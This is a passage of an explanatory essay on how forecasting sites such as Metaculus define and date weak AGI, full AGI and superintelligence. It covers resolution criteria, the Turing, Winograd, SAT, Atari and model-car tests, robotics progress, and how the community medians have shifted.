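# How forecasters define weak AGI, full AGI and superintelligence, and why the gap between the first two depends on the definition

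## What a forecasting question about AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across the great majority of cognitive tasks, as opposed to AI for a single job such as chess or translation. Forecasters usually give dates for three milestones: weak AGI, full AGI and superintelligence (ASI). On Metaculus, a website that collects and scores volunteers' forecasts, weak AGI means one system that passes four tests a typical college-educated person could pass. Full AGI there means one system that passes four harder tests, including a robotic one, that at least some people could pass. Superintelligence means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at every task, or far exceeds them, depending on the definition.

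The forecast date for AGI can shift by decades depending on the test used to define it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives two medians from the same 2023 survey of AI researchers, for events that would sound much the same to most readers. The median was 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

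### How a question resolves

A forecasting question has a title and resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when the question counts as answered and what the answer is. The criteria matter more than the title. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract because forecasters agree to be scored on those terms. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, one of them will probably score badly through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

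Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and they follow its written text whenever they can. They resolve it as Ambiguous if reports conflict and nobody can establish what happened, and they annul it if the facts are clear but the criteria don't fit them. Metaculus gives the example of a question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition". The question didn't clearly define the word, which researchers use differently depending on the fusion method and on what they count as energy going in and coming out, so it never got a real answer. For a few unusually important questions, Metaculus names a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to decide the resolution.

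Forecasters answer a "when" question by spreading probability across possible dates rather than naming a single date. Metaculus combines each person's latest forecast into a community prediction, giving newer forecasts more weight, and displays the median and the middle-half range (the 25th to the 75th percentile). If the median is ten years away and the range runs from four years to thirty, the community gives the event a 25% chance of happening within four years, a 50% chance of happening within ten, and a 25% chance of taking more than thirty. Even if forecasters are perfectly calibrated, the actual date should fall outside the middle-half range half of the time.

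The upper tail of a forecast can extend more than a century. When about 1,500 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the community still put a 1.7% probability on a date after December 2199, the last date in the question's range. A tail like that barely affects the median but can make the average much later. If five dates are equally likely, 3, 6, 10, 30 and 100 years away, the median is 10 years and the average is almost 30. This matters when comparing sites because Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market with the same criteria, displays an expected date rather than a median.

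By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. The weak AGI question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020 and closes in January 2200, so a forecast can go 18 years without an update before it is withdrawn. That does very little to guard against stale forecasts, so the extra weight on recent forecasts has to limit their influence instead.

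### Why nobody can forecast "AGI" as it stands

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include the Clairvoyance Test, a check from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question isn't ready if someone who could see the future still couldn't say whether its criteria had been met. One example in the guidelines that fails is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators", because it is unclear how to define such a goal or tell it from other kinds.

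The question "When will AGI arrive?" has the same problem. Even a clairvoyant who knew every AI system of the next fifty years, including its exam scores, its mistakes and the jobs it took over, would have to ask what the questioner meant by AGI. Someone first has to turn the idea into conditions that people can check, which is called operationalization.

More evidence about AI systems does not remove the need to specify a definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to assess the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or skill at learning new things, and it could not be judged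 under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are only an illustration and are becoming dated. Still, better data alone seems unlikely to make the five families agree, because they measure different things.

Aguilera Briones also distinguishes the purposes a definition can serve. A regulator needs a verdict that interested parties cannot manipulate. Someone guarding against dangerous systems will accept false alarms in exchange for early warning. A forecaster mostly wants a target that follows a measurable trend, and a definition that provides one can still be a poor basis for law.

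How precisely a question defines AGI also affects the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms have to narrow the target to make it checkable. They argue that narrower targets are easier to reach, so dates from platforms are probably earlier than dates from surveys with broader definitions. That seems right for tests on which AI developers already compete. It is less clear for a question that requires every item on a list, because a single item that nobody has much reason to attempt can delay the date.

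### The choices that every definition makes

A definition precise enough to forecast has to specify seven things. Many definitions leave some of them implicit, so two people can read the same forecast date and picture different events.

A forecasting question about AGI first has to specify which tasks count. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, meant the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) review nine definitions in the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, and object that the economic one may leave out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence. The question also has to specify how many of the tasks an AI must be able to do, because one that can do 95% of them meets a definition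 that says "most" but not one that says "every".

The question must also specify a reference population, meaning the people the AI is measured against, at a stated date and with stated tools. The weak AGI question on Metaculus (2023) refers to "a typical college-educated human". *AGI*, an explainer from METR, which evaluates AI systems, sets the bar at expert level. The definition by the writers Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, which appears in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires AI to beat "the smartest humans".

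Percentiles also need a specified population, even though they look more exact than these phrases. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare an AI's English writing with that of fluent, literate adults. The choice of population can make a large difference. If one adult in ten can program, the median programmer is at about the 95th percentile of all adults. The date matters because people improve as their tools do. The Metaculus question on superintelligence, casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), sets a fixed standard by using the humans of 2021. Resources matter too, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" doesn't specify a fixed resource budget. Even for a well-specified population, data may be lacking. Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*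 (2026), acknowledges that existing measures "lack robust comparisons to human performance".

Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must be able to do physical work. The full AGI question requires a system that can assemble a model car. Morris and colleagues don't require physical tasks, because they think the ability to do them makes a system more general but should not be a precondition for AGI. They do require a system to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help.

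A forecasting question about AGI has to specify how reliable the system must be. On the full AGI question, as Manifold reproduces it, a single demonstration of the car assembly is enough. A system that succeeds in 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, so it would very likely pass despite being too unreliable to employ. Morris and colleagues treat reliability as part of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but isn't dependably correct, is broad but doesn't yet perform well enough.

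Some definitions also require one system to do all the tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post on the weak AGI question, explains that four separate AIs "cobbled together" would not count. Economic definitions tend to be looser, since an employer can replace a worker with five separate programs.

A definition of AGI can be based on what AI is able to do or on what people use it for. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability existence is when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when widely used products or workflows include that ability. Societal transformation is when AI begins to have significant, measurable effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or the balance between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI within five years and an economist who expects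 no major effect on jobs for twenty years can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

It is unclear how far apart the stages lie. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a capable enough AI might speed up its own deployment. Morris and colleagues would define AGI by potential alone, because a deployment test brings in legal and social obstacles unrelated to the technology. METR lists financial thresholds at the other extreme, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. The Metaculus questions fall in between. They require a public announcement but not actual use, so a model that a company keeps to itself doesn't count.

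Finally, a question has to specify who decides whether AGI has arrived. A Manifold market on the time between AGI and superintelligence defined neither term and left both to a monthly poll of users. AGI would count as having arrived in the first month when more people voted yes than no. When the market opened, about a third of respondents already thought that weak AGI existed. The full AGI question can resolve in three ways, whichever comes first: a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the system's developers, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two experts the author chooses. The committee option is in tension with current Metaculus guidelines, which say that authors should not have any power to resolve questions. Relying on developers is a problem because a company may gain a good deal from announcing AGI. Aguilera Briones recommends that anyone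 who adopts a definition ask who wrote it, who profits if the answer is yes, who certifies it and who may change it later.

### Three kinds of definition

Some forecasters define a milestone by a list of tests. The Metaculus questions on weak and full AGI do this, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a list of five tasks that includes understanding a novel and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Forecasting sites favor such lists because an outsider can check whether a system has passed. Morris and colleagues grant that failing some of Marcus's tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but they doubt that passing all of them would show that it is.

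Other definitions, including those in surveys of researchers and OpenAI's charter, compare AI with human workers. METR defines AGI as a system that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it "at an expert level", even when a project lasts for months. This is much closer to what most people want to know, but nobody can run the comparison for every occupation, and "at an expert level" leaves room for argument about quality, supervision and cost. That vagueness is workable in a survey, where nobody has to rule on whether the prediction came true, but a forecasting site has to resolve its questions.

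The third kind of definition depends on a decision that a company would make. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, defines its Automated Coder as AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition needs no list of tasks and no percentile, because the company would weigh quality, speed, cost and reliability together. The drawback is that no company is likely to face this choice, and the people best placed to say what a company would choose are its own employees.

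## The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI"

Metaculus opened the weak AGI question on 18 January 2020. Published surveys of AI researchers disagreed by decades at the time, and one of them had a middle-half range that ran from 2040 to well past 2100. The question's author, who posts as Anthony, wanted to narrow that range. The criteria at first defined "artificial general intelligence", with no qualifier. By March 2023 the question had become Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), and the criteria defined a "weakly general" system instead. A single software system has to do all of the following:

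- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande or a comparable set on which people score 90% or more;
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students on the full mathematics section of a standard SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages;
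- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from visual input and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The text describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. That is doubtful for the SAT, because about three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile (600 out of 800 in 2016).

### The Turing test

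In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to pass as the human, and then decides which is which. The Loebner Prize, which Hugh Loebner launched in 1990, was an annual contest of this sort. It dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended, so no program can now win its silver medal. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as Ambiguous. The weak AGI question only requires a test of the same type, which anyone could organise.

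*On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the format of the 2018 finals. Four judges questioned four programs and four humans over four rounds. In each round, each judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes, so every program faced 100 minutes of questioning. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The chatbot Mitsuku, which won the bronze medal that year, fell far short of that.

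The post points out that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If a program is indistinguishable from a person, each judge can only guess, and the chance that at least two of four guess wrong is 11 in 16, about 69%. A perfect imitation would therefore miss the silver medal in almost a third of contests and win three in a row only about a third of the time. The criteria include the word "reliably" but give no number of contests or pass rate, so it is unclear whether even a perfect imitation would qualify.

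Language models have since done better than perfect imitation would predict. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran a three-party test in which each interrogator talked to a human and an AI at once and had to choose the human. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), 284 people each took part in eight five-minute rounds, with the roles of interrogator and human witness assigned at random. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time. A program with a 73% chance of fooling each judge would win silver in about 94% of four-judge contests.

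A Finnish experiment gave a less decisive result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) preregistered the prediction that Finnish language and culture would give the model away. Over 36 games, judges made 178 running assessments, of which 37% were correct, 39% incorrect and 24% undecided. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. The paper counts this as a pass because the judges did no better than chance.

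Whether the Finnish result passes under the Loebner rule depends on how undecided verdicts are counted. The model fooled judges in 44% of the games, which is less than half, but judges failed to identify it in 53% if undecided verdicts are included. With only 33 firm verdicts, the result is also compatible with judges being able to identify the machine about two times in three.

Neither experiment clearly meets the wording of the weak AGI question. Metaculus administrators have said they read the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because past judges asked the programs Winograd schema questions. Jones and Bergen's interrogators needed no expertise and had five minutes, compared with 25 for Loebner judges.

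It is hard to know how large an advantage informed judges would have. In Jones and Bergen's exit survey, accuracy had no consistent relationship with self-reported knowledge of language models or with how often people used chatbots, which is some evidence against a large advantage. But knowing about language models is different from having practice at exposing them, and a judge with 25 minutes can find a weak point and keep returning to it. The LessWrong post treats this as the main reason the Turing test is the hardest of the four. It also says that two minutes were usually enough for an unpracticed judge to spot a bot, which the later experiments contradict.

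More capable models don't automatically do better at the Turing test. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot Mitsuku, says an exact answer about Norway's population would look suspicious because most people would have no idea. Refusals can also give a commercial chatbot away, because a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and see whether it responds with a stiff lecture. Developers could probably fix both problems with instructions to the model or further training, but a company has little commercial reason to build a chatbot that hides that it is a chatbot. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, but the evidence it lists for the Turing test comes only from earlier GPT models.

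### The Winograd and SAT tests

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people can resolve with common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Guessing scores about 50%. Winogrande is a larger collection of such problems, and its designers tried to remove word associations that would let a program choose correctly without understanding the sentence.

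According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted the Winograd, SAT and Turing tests as met in February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. He is very likely right about the Winograd test. However, the criteria don't define "robust", and the best-known problem sets are public, so a model may have seen the answers during training. A strict panel might therefore want fresh problems. It would be surprising if the leading models of late 2026 failed them.

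The SAT is an entrance exam for American universities. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solves 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, so the SAT's math should not be an obstacle. The criterion also requires the system to read the problems, including graphs, from images, and a careful demonstration would have to show that too.

Until at least March 2023, the SAT criterion also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Later versions of the text omit this condition. It was nearly impossible to check, because developers train their models on a large part of the public web and seldom disclose exactly what they used. Read strictly, it could have disqualified every leading model for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability. Removing it made the question easier to resolve, so forecasts from before and after the edit are about slightly different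 events.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid, climbing ladders, avoiding skulls and collecting keys. Most Atari games give points every few seconds, but this one gives none until the player has made a long series of exact moves, and a single mistimed jump can kill the explorer. A program that learns by trial and error from its score therefore has almost nothing to learn from at the start.

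The time limit rules out much of the lengthy training that researchers have used on Atari games. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, while researchers commonly train programs on 200 million.

General-purpose models have begun to finish other games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, beat Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps. GPT-6 Astra's run through the puzzle game Portal cost $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. These results don't meet the Montezuma's Revenge criterion, though they make it look achievable. Pokémon Red, for instance, doesn't test timing, because it waits for the player's next move.

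The weak AGI question prompted at least one person to test Operator, a general OpenAI agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen, on video games. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* names Montezuma's Revenge as the criterion that kept the question open, and reports that Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colors. Nobody appears to have published a run in which a general model explores all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within the limit.

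An agent that specialises in games might manage it sooner. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* that Lumine 2 finished the main story of a modern game using only the pixels on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Its developers started from a small language model and trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. The criteria don't specify whether practice on other games counts towards the 100 hours, or whether a model may have read guides to Montezuma's Revenge, as any model trained on the web probably has.

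### Whether the four tests require general intelligence

The criteria require a "unified" system, one integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. According to the question text, this requirement is only meant to rule out separate programs cobbled together, not to test introspection.

This clause requires one system to pass every test, which makes much of the evidence above hard to combine. GPT-4.5 did well in the Turing test, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red and Lumine 2 finished Cyberpunk 2077. AGI Society applies the same principle to GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof and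 GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it, so the proof is not evidence of what Astra can do by itself.

The clause is less clear about AI agents that use tools. Suppose a language model writes a separate program, trains it to play Montezuma's Revenge and reports on its progress. A panel could call this one capable system or two systems cobbled together, and the text supports both readings.

Critics argue that a system could pass all four tests without being general. For example, a developer could fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and recordings of the game. Defenders reply that the unified clause prevents this. The clause does rule out four separate programs, but it doesn't rule out a fine-tuned model, which is a single network and could still explain its answers. Fine-tuning on a few tasks can also make a network worse at dissimilar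 ones, so preparing a model for the tests could make it less general.

The Turing test is a better safeguard than the unified clause because the judge can ask about anything, so the developer can't rely on preparing for only a few topics. But it works only if the judges are demanding. With a lenient five-minute test, the critics' objection would still largely hold.

Even a strict version would leave a gap between weak AGI and most people's idea of AGI. A Loebner conversation lasts 25 minutes, and an SAT mathematics section takes not much more than an hour. None of the four tests measures whether an AI can keep a work project on course for several weeks, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to replace most office workers.

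### Why the question was still open in late 2026

The question can also fail in the opposite way, by staying open for years after a very capable system exists. By September 2026, OpenAI had announced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, had said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same. Yet the question was still open in the latest Metaculus listing, from late July or late October 2026, and there is no sign that it has resolved since.

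Huang's and Brockman's statements would not be enough to resolve the question. Like the full AGI question, it requires a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers, and the statement must address these particular criteria. As AGI Society notes, neither executive named a definition or test. OpenAI could presumably settle the question in a few weeks by running the tests and publishing the results, but nobody has to run them, and a company that can announce a solution to a famous problem gains little by showing that its model can play a 1980s video game. A committee rules on disputed results.

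People who follow the question disagree about which condition will be met last and so set the date. Mollick and the Operator tester point to Montezuma's Revenge, while the LessWrong post points to the Turing test. The Turing test seems the better candidate if Metaculus administrators keep to their stricter reading. One person with a computer could try a model on the game, but a Loebner-style contest needs informed judges, human participants and a model that someone has prepared to pass as a person.

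Another Metaculus forecast gives weak support to this view. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks about learning the game in under 30 minutes, rather than the 100 hours allowed in the weak AGI question. In November 2025 its estimate was 29 April 2026, almost 18 months before the weak AGI median at about that time. Only 62 people had answered, and a program built just for that game could presumably count. Still, those forecasters don't seem to have thought the game would delay weak AGI for long.

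### How the median has moved

In early 2023 the community median was January 2026. Later that year the community gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by July 2024. A LessWrong writer found it hard to imagine how that could happen, and it didn't. In early 2025 the median for Anthony's question was still in 2026, but by June it was 7 February 2027.

The forecast date then kept moving later. In October 2025, when Anthony's question had about 1,700 forecasters, the date was 17 October 2027. It was February 2028 in February 2026 and 23 June 2028 in June 2026. Each time, weak AGI was forecast to be almost exactly two years away.

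The median date moved back by more than 16 months in a year of rapid progress in AI, and most of that change could come simply from time passing without the question resolving. The June 2025 forecast gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 20 November 2025, a 50% chance by 7 February 2027 and a 75% chance by 4 December 2029. Once the November date had passed, forecasters had to drop the first 25% and scale up the remaining 75% to make 100%. The new median is halfway through that remainder, at the old 62.5% point. If the probability between February 2027 and December 2029 is spread evenly, that point falls in early July 2028, close to the actual median in June 2026. So forecasters need not have become more pessimistic about AI, though the year's news seems to have given them little reason to expect this particular set of tests to be passed any sooner.

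The median in the latest listing was 3 September 2027, nearly ten months earlier than in June, which reversed part of the movement toward later dates. The middle-half range ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The listing could date from July or October, so it is unclear whether the release of GPT-6 Astra contributed to the change.

If the October date is correct, a quarter of the community's probability was on dates that had already passed. Some of those forecasts may have been out of date, but forecasting a past date can also be reasonable, because the question resolves to the first date on which the qualifying system and its capabilities were publicly described, even if the ruling comes later. For example, a panel in 2027 could decide that weak AGI had arrived in the summer of 2026.

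A Manifold market on the same milestone used a much looser rule. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, and would resolve YES if weak AGI had arrived by the deadline and industry experts agreed that it had. In March 2025 traders gave this a 29% chance. The Metaculus forecast of early 2025 was similar, with its 25th percentile falling in that year, so the looser rule doesn't seem to have made traders much more optimistic. One trader bet on NO because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified clause, as if the Metaculus criteria applied. Another refused to bet on the agreement of industry experts because such experts are biased. Huang's statement the following year illustrates the concern, because he is an industry expert whose company sells AI chips.

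## The Metaculus question on "general AI"

Matthew Barnett, who has written several Metaculus questions about AI, opened the full AGI question on 23 August 2020, seven months after the weak AGI question appeared. A single software system has to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, from a kit of about 2021 or an equivalent one, when given suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions;
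- average at least 90% across all the tasks in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 academic and professional subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with its first answer to each.

The four tests for general AI only have to be "completable by at least some humans", not necessarily the same ones for each test, whereas the weak AGI tests are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. Probably nobody could pass all four. The MMLU paper estimates that specialists, each answering in their own field, would average about 90%, so a system that passes has to know more than any one person does.

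### MMLU and APPS

Leading models meet the MMLU criterion. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025), a comparison of forecasting questions, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 88.7%. The company's o1 had passed 90% by the end of 2024.

The version of the MMLU criterion that Ånestrand quoted in February 2025 required at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average. By February 2026, the Metaculus text required only the average. Manifold's copy of the criteria still includes the 75% condition, so the two sites could in principle resolve on different dates. A likely reason for the change is that MMLU's answer key contains mistakes, concentrated in a few subjects such as virology, where a system could know the right answers and still score below 75%.

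Another Metaculus question, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), was still open in July 2025, after models had passed 90% on average. This suggests that either it also had a stricter condition or nobody had checked whether it could be resolved.

There is less evidence on APPS. GPT-4 solved 22% of its problems under strict scoring, which allows one submission per problem and requires the program to pass every test case. Ånestrand guessed that OpenAI's o3 would exceed 50%, but noted that developers hadn't tested most of the best models on APPS. No leading model of 2026 seems to have a published score yet.

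Interview-level problems are roughly what a company might give a job applicant, so it would be very surprising if those models couldn't solve them. Faulty test cases in the benchmark might be a bigger obstacle. If more than a tenth of the problems have them, even a perfect programmer would fall short of the required 90%.

### The two-hour Turing test

"Adversarial" here means the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants and to try to expose the machine. Two hours is 24 times as long as the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 did well. A judge could use the time to teach the candidate an invented game, send a photograph of the board and ask for the next move.

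The criteria don't specify how many judges there must be or what share of them the machine has to fool. The system must be able to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed. No one appears to have run a test like this on a leading model, so the criterion was still unmet in late 2026. It is hard to say how a model prepared for the test would do.

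Forecasts for similar tests differ a lot. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 10 May 2029 and an interquartile range from November 2026 to October 2033. If the probability after the median is spread evenly, that gives about a 54% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. The question that Barnett (2020) posted as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* stood at 85% for the same deadline. It concerns a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, whose rules also call for two-hour interviews. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap of about 30 percentage points.

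### The model car

The full AGI question links to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher that sells large model kits in instalments. The real Ferrari was about 4.5 metres long, so the model is a little over half a metre long, and a part 3 centimetres across on the car is less than 4 millimetres across on the model. The builder has to find each part, work out from text and pictures where it goes, hold it steady while fastening it, drive tiny screws and fit flexible tubes. An early mistake may not show until dozens of steps later, when another part won't fit.

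At the start of 2026, no robot could do anything close to this. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) placed the assembly of IKEA furniture at the "early research stage", the lowest of their five categories. The closest demonstration they found was a robot at Berkeley that positioned planks for a shelf. It could handle only one type of plank, the final plank had purpose-built handles, and a human drove all the screws.

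Robots were somewhat better with small objects. They had put earphones into a charging case, turned keys in locks and laced shoes, typically three to five times more slowly than a person. One system inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. But Rivière and Denain found almost no evidence that a robot trained on one lock could open another. They considered this lack of transfer to new objects and settings the main bottleneck.

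Robots learned many of these skills from large numbers of examples. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of manipulation challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch could do. He had expected key insertion to require force sensing, but a model learned to do it by sight after training on recordings of people guiding the robot through the task hundreds of times by remote control. Physical Intelligence, the company that beat the challenges, averaged about 52% reliability on them, according to Rivière and Denain.

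Later in 2026, robots began to complete short assemblies. For *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) gave a two-armed robot a much longer memory of what it had seen and done. Different stages of an assembly can look alike, so a robot without such a memory tends to skip stages or make the wrong movement. Their robot could put together a toy vehicle, which took about two minutes. It also completed all ten stages of an assembly lasting about five minutes in 2 of 10 trials, while none of the comparison systems ever did. They had trained it on five hours of robot data for that ten-stage assembly.

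A robot would complete a ten-stage assembly about twice in ten attempts if it got each stage right 85% of the time. At that rate, it would complete a kit with 100 similar stages about once in ten million attempts. At 99% per stage, it would complete the kit more than a third of the time, and the full AGI question requires only one success. These figures assume that any failed stage ruins the whole assembly. A robot that notices and undoes its mistakes could do far better with the same hands, so error recovery may matter more than further gains in precision.

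Robots are also starting to need fewer demonstrations. NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, a general model for controlling robots, in November 2026. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that the model completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations of those tasks. Its success rate averaged 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Robots previously needed hundreds, so Rivière and Denain's assessment of transfer looks dated after nine months. These results don't show that a robot can carry out a hundred delicate steps in a row, and success varies greatly with the choice of tasks. In April, Ticong (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that robots failed about 88% of household tasks in Stanford's latest AI Index.

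The closest match to the kit's small parts comes from a simulation. *AlphaNIST*, a project published in October 2026, uses a standard board of twenty assembly tasks with parts as small as 4 millimetres. A slightly tilted nut can jam, and a part installed too early can block the gripper's next move. A simulated robot arm learned to assemble ten components by trial and error. Some of its training started from nearly complete assemblies, so it could practice the last steps before it could do the whole job. Nobody had to prescribe the stages. A real robot would still have to cope with worn screws, poor lighting and parts that roll off the table.

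As far as public demonstrations show, the model car criterion was still unmet in late 2026. Meeting it still requires a real robot that can use a screwdriver on very small parts, work for hours, recover from its errors, and follow a printed guide for a kit it hasn't practiced.

The last of these may not be required. Rivière and Denain's furniture test excludes robots trained on the specific model they have to build, but the Metaculus criteria do not, so a company could record thousands of demonstrations with this Ferrari and film one successful run. Opponents could reply that the text requires "general robotic capabilities" and that the car is only an example of what they should achieve. The criteria also allow an "equivalent" kit, and it is unclear whether a large Lego set, with standard pieces and no screws, would count.

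The full AGI question also has a unified clause, and the doubt about AI agents that use tools applies to robots too. Researchers at Anthropic found that general AI models handle objects far better when they supervise a specialised model that moves the robot arm than when they control the arm directly. The combination usually does a little worse than the specialised model alone, though the strongest supervisors help with tasks the specialised model can't do by itself. The first successful build could easily come from such a pair.

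A related Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, gives a rough idea of the timing. Its median in June 2026 was 13 August 2030. A computer has fewer and larger parts than the Ferrari, but the robot has to be on sale, which usually happens later than a first demonstration. Only 19 people had answered, so the forecast deserves little weight.

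### How the general AI median has moved

Metaculus forecasters gave almost the same date in December 2026 as in February 2025, but only after a detour of more than three years.

| Date of forecast | Median for full AGI | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 |
| 13 October 2025 | October 2033 | 8.0 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
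| Late July or late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 to 4.3 |
| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3.4 |

The change to the MMLU criterion can't explain why the forecast dates got later during 2025, since it made the question easier. The passing of time explains some of the shift. In February 2025 the community gave full AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026. If that probability was spread evenly, about 10% of the total probability fell on dates that had passed by October 2025. Removing it moves the median to the old 55th percentile, around November 2031, which accounts for less than half of the actual shift. The rest must come from people who changed their minds or from the roughly 300 forecasters who joined in between.

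The return to earlier dates during 2026 is more striking, because the passing of time pushes the median later. Between late February and early December, the median moved three years earlier. The middle-half range also narrowed. It ran from October 2026 to April 2038 in the first forecast, and from March 2028 to October 2036 in the Metaculus listing of late July or late October. Forecasters no longer expected the earliest dates and thought the latest ones less likely than before.

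Robots probably didn't cause the change. Metaculus users can suggest and vote on "key factors" behind a forecast. In December 2026, the top factors included funding, regulation, a war over Taiwan and a November post in which the AI Futures Project said it expects AI to start improving itself rapidly in 2027. None mentioned robotic assembly or Turing tests. The list is poor evidence, partly because some labels look backwards. For example, a loss of funding for AI companies appears as something that would hasten AGI. Still, the list fits the suspicion that many people forecast their own idea of AGI and pay little attention to the model car requirement. A more charitable reading is that they expect AI researchers to speed up robotics along with everything else, in which case news about software is a good reason to move the date.

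Forecasters who do follow the criteria probably expect the robot condition to be met last. In October 2025, the median date for the long Turing test was more than four years earlier than the median for full AGI, and the written tests were already within reach or close to it.

### Whether the question deserves the name "full AGI"

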